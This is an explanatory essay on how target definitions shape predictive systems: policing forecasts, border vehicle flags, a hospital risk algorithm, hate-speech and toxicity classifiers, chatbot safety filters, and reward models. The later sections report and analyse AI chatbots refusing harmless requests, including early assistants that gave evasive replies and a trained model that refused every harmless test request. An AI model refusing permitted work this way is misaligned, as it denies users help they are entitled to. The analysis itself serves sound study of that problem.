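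Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this argument on drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in some largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. They then gave the police records to a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces. Officers following its forecasts would have encountered Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

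In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data each day. The algorithm's predictions increasingly placed most crime in the areas it had already chosen. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the company as saying it used "the most objective data available". That reply is reasonable for some offences. Car owners usually report thefts because they need to claim on their insurance, so theft records depend less on where officers patrol than drug records do, since people have no similar reason to report their own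 drug use.

Other critics suggested that reports from the public would have given a fairer picture than arrests. Lum answers in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked, that the Oakland data already included reports that had not led to an arrest. People's willingness to report crime also varies between neighbourhoods, partly because their trust in the police varies. Using public reports can weaken the feedback, since people report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby. But a model trained on these reports will still underestimate crime in places where people have stopped calling the police.

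Surveys that ask a sample of residents about crimes against them collect data without relying on the police. Researchers can use them to check how much crime is missing from police records, as Lum and Isaac did with the health survey, but national surveys rarely have enough respondents in one neighbourhood to train a local forecast. They also cannot identify individual offenders, so they are of little use for a system like Chicago's.

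Evidence from actual patrols is less alarming than the Oakland simulation. In trials in Los Angeles, the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm-guided and ordinary patrols. This suggests that the algorithm did not worsen existing disparities, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both kinds of patrol shared.

### What a different target did in a hospital

Disputes about police data are hard to resolve because nobody has a complete list of who committed which crimes. Hospitals have better records of who is ill. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used such records in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* to measure what happens when developers change the target variable.

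"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" describes a commercial algorithm that selected patients with complex health needs for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, rather than how ill the patient was. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

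The researchers then trained new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own national data and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

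The experiment is unusually clear because almost nothing else changed. An engineer who checked the original model against its own target, cost, would have found that it predicted well for both groups. Cost could be the right target for an insurer that only wanted to save money. The number of chronic conditions is also imperfect, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses.

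Chicago's developers could have run a similar comparison by training one model on victims and another on people arrested for shootings, with the same inputs, and comparing the two sets of names. The city's records already distinguished the two groups. Posadas reports that a federal grant was meant to pay for "greater differentiation between offender and victim". Separate models would have shown commanders which people needed protection, although the offender model would still have learned from arrests.

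### Suspicious journeys and suspicious spending

Some newer systems do not need a past arrest. The US Border Patrol collects number plates from cameras across the country, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose journeys look unusual. Agents pass some of these vehicles' details to local police, who find a traffic violation that justifies a stop. Tau and Burke (2025) report in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* that the agency set its own criteria for suspicion. Drivers have attracted attention for using back roads, driving a rental car or making a short trip to the border region.

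The positive class is presumably meant to be people who smuggle drugs, money or migrants, but the algorithm can detect only people who drive as smugglers are thought to drive. In 2022 sheriff's deputies in Texas stopped Alek Schott, who had driven from Houston to a town near the border, stayed overnight and gone to a business meeting with a colleague. They held him for more than an hour, searched the car and found nothing. In February 2025 police stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for going 5 miles per hour over the limit while he was driving parcels to the border for a small transport company. They found no contraband but arrested him over thousands of dollars in cash, which the company said came from its customers. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the company's owner spent about $20,000 on legal fees.

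Nobody has published a reliable figure for the system's precision. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that 85% of stops found contraband once the agent had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no seizures based on driving patterns alone. The deputy who stopped Schott said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". The three may have been describing different kinds of stop. The agency says that strict policies and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers. One former official called the technology a more sophisticated version of the hunches that agents have always followed.

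In *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, Cox (2026) found that the agency also examines people's finances, and identified Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in Washington state and Texas. One of these teams prompted a stop in Montana in May 2026. The driver, Kyle William Olson, worked on a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking cannabis home to Wisconsin. An officer told Olson he was stopped for a partly obscured number plate.

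The agent's own document gave a different reason, which Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* quotes as "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The agent had also looked at Olson's previous arrests. The flag was correct in that Olson, who now faces charges of driving under the influence and possession with intent to distribute, was carrying drugs. But someone who works in a legal cannabis business may well have finances that resemble a dealer's, and one successful search doesn't show how many such people the teams flag.

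The agency refused to describe its targeting criteria. In October 2026, the privacy advocacy group EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* reported that the agency had also refused to explain how it obtained the financial records. Drivers rarely learn that an algorithm flagged them, because the police report normally mentions only the traffic violation. Drivers who don't know about the flag can't challenge the definition behind it, and a court sees a traffic violation, such as an obscured number plate, instead of the flag. In a November 2025 letter quoted in the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm That Uncovered Federal Border Surveillance Scheme* (2025), Senator Ed Markey told the agency to "immediately cease" monitoring Americans in this way. A year later, Laperruque wrote in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026) that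 stops prompted by an algorithm appeared to be becoming more common.

### The European ban on predicting crime from profiling alone

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act bans part of this practice. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of their personal data, for instance to predict their behaviour. The Act's introductory text lists nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car among the characteristics that cannot justify such a prediction by themselves. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since that August companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether, and how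 much, its own police can be fined.

The word "solely" narrows the ban. The ban doesn't cover a system that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, police may use software to analyse a suspect whom a witness has identified. Systems that use more than profiling to assess a person's risk of offending are generally legal but count as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation. Forecasts about places are also generally outside the ban, according to European Commission guidelines from February 2025, so a European police force could probably still use an algorithm like PredPol's.

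A European version of Chicago's list would be harder to defend under the Act. A computer used personal data to make a prediction about each person, without any evidence of a particular crime. Past arrests are facts about a person, but they are not directly linked to a shooting that hasn't happened. Adding victims to the prediction target would probably not exempt the system from the ban, because it would still predict offending. A model that predicted only who would be shot would fall outside the ban, since being shot is not an offence. But if police then used its output to look for suspects, as they did in Chicago, they might be using it for the purpose the Act prohibits.

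Vehicle flags are harder to classify. The Act's introductory text allows customs authorities to use software that predicts where drugs are likely to be, for example based on known trafficking routes. A system that flags lorries on such a route seems to fit that description, but one that flags a driver because of their hotel bookings and bank records looks much more like profiling, even if both lead to the same roadside search.

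## Offensive, hateful or merely on the topic: the positive class in harmful-content classifiers

A content filter directly analyzes the material it classifies, whereas a crime forecast relies on police records. But the filter usually has only the text to go on. A slur may come from someone attacking a group or from a member of that group greeting a friend, and a question about nerve agents may come from a poisoner or a toxicology student. Social media filters mostly have to rate how bad a post is, while chatbot filters mostly have to infer what a request is for.

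### Hateful or only offensive

Early hate-speech classifiers often counted all offensive language as hateful. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues tried to separate the two. They collected tweets containing words from Hatebase, an online list of terms that internet users had identified as hateful, and paid crowdworkers to label about 25,000 of them as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They defined hate speech for the crowdworkers as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members, and warned them that an offensive word did not necessarily make a tweet hateful. At least three people labelled each tweet, and the researchers used the majority label.

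Annotators labeled 5% of the tweets hateful and 76% offensive by majority vote. Every tweet contained a word from the list, so a filter that flagged tweets with those words as hate speech would have been wrong about 19 times out of 20.

The published data set has 1,430 hateful tweets and 19,190 offensive ones. If a developer merged the two into one positive class, 6.9% of the tweets flagged by a classifier that learned it perfectly would be hateful. Davidson and colleagues objected that merging the categories treats many ordinary people as hate speakers and fails to distinguish serious hate speech from everyday swearing. These proportions apply only to tweets selected for their vocabulary, but offensive language is probably much more common than hate speech on most platforms.

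Hate speech remained hard to detect even with separate categories for hateful and offensive tweets. The best classifier had an overall F1 score of 0.90, but it found only 61% of the hateful tweets, and only 44% of the tweets it labeled hateful were actually hateful. It labeled just 5% of the 19,190 offensive tweets as hateful, but that is about 960 tweets, more than the roughly 870 hateful tweets it classified correctly.

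The crowdworkers also tended to label racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist words as merely offensive, although the definition did not require this.

Some current language models make a similar distinction. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models on 421 sentence templates, changing only the group each sentence was about. All four were over 95% accurate on the full test, averaged across hateful and harmless sentences. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about six other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points.

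The models also had to explain their answers. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hatred of women, it described the statement as personal dislike or an attack on an individual, but described the same sentence about another group as an attack on that group. A model's explanation may not reveal how it reached its answer, but the contrast suggests that Hy4 applied a narrower meaning of "hate" when the target was women. Giving the models a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. The definition did not mention immigrants, and one model missed more hatred of them when given it.

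### Dialect in the labels

Labellers can also mistake a person's dialect for aggression. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw, rated "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic. Speakers of the dialect don't find the second sentence offensive.

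Sap and colleagues estimated the dialect of each tweet in the 2017 data from its vocabulary. Tweets in African American English were much more likely to have an "offensive" label (a correlation of 0.42) but very slightly less likely to have a "hate speech" label (−0.06). The dialect bias was therefore mostly in the "offensive" category, and merging the two categories would have carried it into the positive class.

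A classifier trained on these labels wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, presumably because so many of those tweets were labeled "offensive" and it could reproduce the labels. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for speakers of the dialect.

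The researchers then tested whether the labels would change if labellers knew more about the writer. Separate groups of crowdworkers judged the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and a third had to consider the writer's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| What labellers considered | Could offend someone | Offends me |
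|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row were statistically significant except in the dialect group's answers about their own feelings. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

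The experiment shows that the label depends on what the labeller knows, not which label is right. A platform that wants to spare readers from upsetting words might reasonably prefer labels made without context, since many readers won't know the writer either, but one looking for abuse has good reason to prefer labels made with context.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets. Labellers' beliefs can also affect the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, cites a 2022 experiment in which labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

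### Dialect and reclaimed slurs in newer filters

Newer tests still show a dialect penalty, though which dialect is penalized varies. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a popular open toxicity model, on average rated text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic as text in standard American English.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,616 image requests in five English dialects. An open filter called NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service missed slightly more harmful requests in African American English, catching 26.9% of them compared with 30.0% in standard English.

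Kim and colleagues also added random typing errors to the standard requests to test whether the filters were reacting to any unusual text, but the errors did not reproduce the pattern. Retraining NSFW-T on equal amounts of each dialect reduced the gap, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the mix of dialects in the training data.

Reclaimed slurs are harder, because the same word can be an insult or a sign of affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine moderation systems and general language models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems' agreement with the majority was close to chance overall (kappa between −0.10 and 0.30) and worst for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, an open safety filter, flagged every reclaimed use, although its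 developers designed it for chatbot requests, not social media posts.

Part of this disagreement arises because the labellers had to suppose that the writer belonged to the group, and a filter usually lacks that information. If an outsider had posted the same words, those labellers might well have called them derogatory.

Chance and Chang also tried changing the definition. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy as input each time it runs, so they added a statement that reclaimed language was not a violation. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model's F1 score for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because it scored both kinds of use lower. This was much like raising the threshold, and it risked letting more real abuse through.

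### Dangerous requests and their harmless neighbours

Perspective API defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A message that swears at a chatbot would probably meet that definition, but HaloGuard, a filter for chatbots, scores it near zero because the user is not asking for anything dangerous. The hardest cases for HaloGuard are polite questions from people whose work or studies involve dangerous subjects.

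Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced constitutional classifiers in January 2025. Its staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless classes of content. It allows a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. A language model then writes many example requests and answers for each class, which are labelled according to that class. Smaller models are trained on these examples to check users' requests and Claude's answers. Whoever writes the list can therefore set *λ* for an adjacent category directly, for instance by declaring school chemistry harmless.

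An early prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic reported that a revised version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 it reported that a newer version, which reads each answer together with the question, refused 0.05% of traffic. Both figures are Anthropic's own measurements. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) left constitutional classifiers out of its comparison of 33 moderation systems because other organisations generally can't use them separately from the models they protect.

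Astroware AI, a small American company, published an open system based on the same idea in July 2026. Its report, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), describes a constitution with 29 harmful topics and 17 harmless ones, divided into 2,940 narrow subjects. Each harmful topic has "harmless-boundary" classes. The arson entry, for instance, lists words that arsonists and legitimate users both use, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and names fire investigation and fire-science education as the uses a filter is most likely to confuse with arson.

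For every harmful subject, the developers create a matching harmless one that keeps the topic and as much of the alarming vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose. A classifier can rely on the word "accelerant" if it appears only in harmful training requests, but needs other information if the word appears equally often in fire investigators' questions. The full data set has about 1.26 million examples.

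| Type of example | Share of HaloGuard's data |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 35.0% |
| Harmless but close to a harmful topic | 47.9% |
| Harmless, from general topics | 17.2% |

The general examples are meant to stop the filter from flagging everyday requests. On average across seven public tests, the smaller of the two HaloGuard models wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

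When the developers added other languages, they at first translated only the harmful prompts, not their harmless counterparts. The filter then treated foreign scripts as a sign of danger, and scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Translating the harmless prompts too reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On a separate multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts, 22.5% of harmless prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and 68.5% of those in Indic languages. The developers attribute the last figure to limited training data for those languages.

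Matched examples cannot solve the whole problem, because an arsonist can claim to be a fire investigator. HaloGuard's developers deal with this partly by keeping usable instructions out of the harmless examples. The boundary therefore depends on how much practical detail someone asks for as well as on their stated purpose, and the classifier may still label a request harmful when it comes from a fire investigator who needs that detail.

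### One category in several taxonomies

Most companies organise their filters around a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm that count. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) collected the definitions of 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks. Nearly all the general ones have a category for violence, but their definitions differ. If a pupil asks a chatbot how the assassins killed Julius Caesar and it explains that they stabbed him, the answer may count as violence under some definitions but not others.

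| Taxonomy | What the violence category covers | The question about Caesar |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Answers that enable, encourage or endorse violent crimes | Negative |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Content that depicts death, violence or injury | Positive |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | Language related to physical acts intended to hurt or kill | Positive |
| NVIDIA's Aegis | Help with violence, encouragement of it, or vivid descriptions | Positive only if the answer is vivid |
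| MLCommons AILuminate | "Unacceptable responses" about violent crimes | Depends on what is unacceptable |

The last column applies each definition literally, and a real classifier might behave differently. But a company that bought OpenAI's or Microsoft's filter for a history website would have to decide how to handle text about Caesar, which Llama Guard's definition excludes from the positive class.

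AILuminate is a safety test from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. It covers twelve hazards: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, specialised advice and sexual content. A shared list makes filters easier to compare, but developers who adopt it may still change what it covers.

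da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, reduced the twelve hazards to seven classes. They merged hazards that had too few training examples or that seemed to share features a model could detect. Hate went with defamation, and sexually explicit content went with sexual crimes. An operator who allows erotic fiction but wants to block advice on committing sexual offences can't separate them by adjusting that class's threshold. The researchers also used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 training prompts, so the new models largely inherited Meta's interpretation of each hazard.

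The choice of categories can matter more than their wording. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines text that older filters had passed but newer safety models classified as unsafe. For Llama Guard, 68.6% of these unsafe classifications concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the older filters did not cover. For Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 22.8% concerned "politically sensitive topics", which is not among the MLCommons hazard categories.

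A taxonomy can also leave out a case that matters. Egal and Taskin looked for a category that covered a child who tells a chatbot about abuse, perhaps by mentioning during homework that a parent's boyfriend hurt her arm, and found none. Of the 144 categories defined clearly enough to classify, 104 concerned the content a model produces, 25 concerned what the user intends, and 15 concerned the user's own situation. None of the 15 covered harm that another person was inflicting on the user.

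Egal and Taskin gave six chat services five invented messages in which a child disclosed abuse. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. Adding "child abuse" to a list of prohibited topics would not help, because blocking the child's message would make things worse. The researchers do not propose a detector, partly because children often make ordinary complaints about their parents and partly because alerting a parent could endanger the child. A developer can't decide whether such messages should count as positive until someone decides what a positive result would trigger.

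### When the test label may be wrong

Different definitions also make errors hard to count. Astroware staff took 1,420 cases in which HaloGuard disagreed with a benchmark and checked each against their own constitution.

| Verdict on the disagreement | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's label was wrong | 731 | 51.5% |
| HaloGuard was wrong | 648 | 45.6% |
| Unclear | 41 | 2.9% |

For example, the benchmarks had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, but the staff considered both harmless. After the staff corrected the labels, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, although the model had not changed.

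Many people would agree with the staff about the jokes. But the staff judged the benchmark by their own definition, the one they had used to train the model, so some of these "wrong" labels may only reflect a broader idea of harm. One disputed prompt asked in Spanish how to "stalk" photos on Facebook. The staff called it safe because looking at public photos is legal, but the opposite label would be defensible in a benchmark concerned with harassment. The staff blamed the benchmark for 77% of HaloGuard's apparent misses but only 3% of its false alarms, and accepted nearly all the other false alarms as real errors.

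Wang and Song found a similar disagreement about hate speech. All four models got the same sentence wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. These shared errors were concentrated in abuse aimed at individuals, which the models often labeled as hate speech but the benchmark did not. A company that wants to remove such abuse would probably prefer the models' answers.

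According to *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", where "controversial" covers cases that depend on an operator's policy. Like the separate "offensive" label of 2017, this keeps an adjacent category separate from the positive class, so that each operator can decide later whether to include it.

### How often filters flag harmless requests

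How often a filter flags harmless requests depends heavily on which requests the testers choose. In the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, the best moderation systems caught 93% to 96% of harmful requests while rarely flagging harmless ones. Their test contained 1,100 clearly harmful requests and 300 clearly harmless ones, and deliberately left out borderline cases. It is a fair test of whether a filter can recognize clearly harmful requests, but a hospital or a newspaper, whose users often ask about dangerous subjects for good reasons, would learn little from it about how many of those questions the filter would block.

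Other tests concentrate on prompts near the boundary between harmful and harmless. XSTest consists largely of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. da Cruz Filho and colleagues set aside 600 harmless prompts, favouring those that resembled violations. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of them, and the smallest text-generating model they had trained on its labels flagged 3.8%. A chatbot may also refuse harmless requests because of its training, even without a filter, so users are likely to meet more refusals than these figures suggest.

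False alarms can also accumulate as a taxonomy grows. GLiGuard, a small filter from the company Fastino Labs, checks each prompt for 14 kinds of harm and overrides its general "safe" verdict if it finds any of them. If each check wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts, and the errors were independent, the share with at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.995¹⁴ ≈ 6.8%

Real errors tend to overlap, which would make the total smaller. Zaratiana and colleagues adopted the rule because it gave the best average score in their tests, so the extra detections apparently outweighed the extra false alarms. An operator with mostly harmless traffic might conclude otherwise.

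### The case for a broad filter when one miss could be catastrophic

Some harms are so severe that many false alarms may be acceptable for each dangerous request caught. Suppose that 1 request in a million would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A filter that catches that request and flags 0.05% of the rest will block about 500 harmless requests for each dangerous one. The filter is worthwhile if answering the dangerous request would be more than 500 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That is clearly true of a weapon that could kill thousands of people but not of a cruel joke, so an operator has good reason to draw the boundary differently for each kind of harm.

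HaloGuard's constitution sorts topics into four levels of risk. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are in the "critical" level, where a narrow range of content counts as harmless. Hate speech and self-harm are in the "sensitive" level, where the range is wide because false alarms are common and people may be looking for support.

As argued earlier, an agency worried about misses should usually lower its threshold rather than change its labels. That advice is less useful here, because if a vaccine researcher and a terrorist send exactly the same question, a filter that reads only the question can't stop one without stopping the other, whatever its labels or threshold. It might be more honest for the operator to declare the detailed method off limits than to pretend that the filter can detect intent. A narrow definition still helps when the wording does reveal something, as when one person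 asks how doctors treat an infection and another asks how to make it spread more easily.

The best argument against a broad filter is that some needless refusals do serious harm. A refusal that delays a vaccine or leaves a hospital's network open to attack could lead to deaths, even though refusing a joke does almost no harm and a user can often rephrase a question or, on some platforms, appeal. Refusing to explain a method may also prevent very little harm if the method is already in a standard textbook. Both points reduce the acceptable number of false alarms, though it could remain large for the most dangerous weapons.

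### One model with two boundaries

If an operator can't tell a researcher from an attacker by the text of a request, it can ask for information about the person. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A detailed question about a software flaw could therefore count as positive from a member of the public and negative from an approved security firm.

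The threshold rule *F* / (*F* + *M*) supports this arrangement. Suppose that answering a dangerous question about a virus is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, so the threshold is about 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 members of the public who ask the question intend harm, compared with 1 in 100,000 people at approved laboratories. Under the rule, the classifier should refuse the public and answer the laboratories. A needless refusal is also likely to do more harm at a laboratory, which would raise the threshold there and strengthen the case for answering.

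Both estimates depend on how well Anthropic checks applicants, and an approved organisation may still employ someone dangerous. The arrangement also makes the class definition depend partly on whether the user belongs to an organisation. A self-taught security researcher with no employer may want to fix the same flaw as the approved firm, but will have to ask Fable.

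## Preferences as labels: the boundary inside a reward model

A filter outside the chatbot checks users' requests and the chatbot's answers. Developers also train the chatbot itself to refuse some requests, often without defining which ones. They show labellers two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and further training adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores higher.

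### How a slight preference becomes a near-certain refusal

The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. Developers fit the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*) turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that on borderline requests, such as a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, labellers prefer a refusal to a helpful answer 60% of the time. Solving the equation gives the refusal a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

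Training then raises the chatbot's average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities of each answer are from the old ones. If π₀ stands for the old probabilities and π for the new ones, the best trade-off is

π ∝ π₀ exp(*r*/β)

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula, but its β is the inverse of the one used here.

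For simplicity, suppose only two answers are possible, a standard refusal and a standard helpful reply, and the chatbot initially refuses 20% of borderline requests. The odds of a refusal are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. The formula multiplies these odds by exp(0.405/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, so the odds rise to 14.4 and the chatbot refuses 93.5% of borderline requests.

| β | Refusal rate if 60% of choices favour refusing | Refusal rate if 40% do |
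|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 36.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 65.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 93.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.01% |

At β = 0.1, a change of 20 percentage points in the labellers' choices turns a chatbot that nearly always refuses into one that almost never does. The refusal rate matches the labellers' 60% only when β is about 0.23. An ordinary classifier would keep more of the disagreement, because it would score such requests at about 0.6 and let the operator set the threshold.

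A real chatbot can give a vast number of answers, which the reward model scores separately, and developers may stop training long before the chatbot reaches the optimum. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Like a broad label, the preference can also affect harmless requests that resemble borderline ones, such as those that mention poison.

### Why early assistants became evasive

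*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of comparisons used to train Anthropic's early assistants. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* answer. The answer they did not choose then counted as the better one in training.

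The researchers did not define harm but "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions", hoping that a variety of views would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked data set. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. In a later check, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, while random guessing would have matched them 50% of the time.

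Many of the resulting models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed this partly on refusing being easy to learn. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on harmlessness, while a helpful answer takes more skill. The crowdworkers had also continued each hostile conversation from the more harmful answer, so beyond the first exchange the models never learned sophisticated replies, such as explaining why a request was harmful or talking the user out of it.

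*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, gives the simpler explanation that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The two explanations are compatible. The penalty would also have done little to restrain the models, because Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001. In the two-answer example, the penalty for moving from 20% to 100% refusals would then be 0.0016 points, against a gain of about 0.32.

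Anthropic partly solved the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help. This moved the boundary without anyone relabelling a request, so whoever chooses the mix of training requests also helps decide what the chatbot refuses.

### Attempts to write the boundary down

Developers have since tried to put more of the boundary in writing. Their methods differ in who writes the definition and who applies it.

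| Method | Who writes the definition | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | Nobody, beyond a brief instruction | Crowdworkers |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | Researchers | A language model that grades each answer |
| BeaverTails | The data set's creators | Crowdworkers |
| Claude's 2026 constitution | Mainly two Anthropic authors | Claude models, among others |

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's method. Its example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and each area includes a category of adjacent requests that the chatbot should answer. For example, the chatbot should write a story in which the main character commits suicide, but sympathetically decline if a user asks for a painless suicide method.

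The researchers broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, such as whether an answer contains an apology or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The researchers add a weighted sum of these probabilities to the ordinary reward, choosing the weights so that sample answers rank in the order the policy requires. A needless refusal then loses points even if the ordinary reward model favours it. The method needed only 518 answers labelled by hand, but it depends on a language model that can judge the statements accurately. The largest model was correct 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

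Mu and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings from experienced annotators. A slight imbalance in the data led the first chatbot trained with this reward model to refuse every harmless request in their test, although safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's data. The instructions had not specified how often annotators should include a refusal among the bad answers to harmless requests, and only a third of these requests had one. As a result, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The researchers added a refusal to the bad answers for every harmless request and trained the chatbot again. The table shows how people judged the corrected version and two others.

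| Training data | Harmless requests refused | Answers with prohibited content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Helpfulness comparisons and human safety ratings | 15.3% | 0% |
| Helpfulness comparisons and written rules | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The rules gave the best balance by the researchers' measure, which gives equal weight to avoiding prohibited answers and avoiding needless refusals. A developer who considers a prohibited answer much worse than a needless refusal might prefer the version trained on human ratings.

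Written rules did not remove disagreement about which requests were adjacent. Human annotators agreed with only 85% of the automatic labels that marked a training request as one to answer. Mu and colleagues also assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already settled the policy, and do not address how they should settle it.

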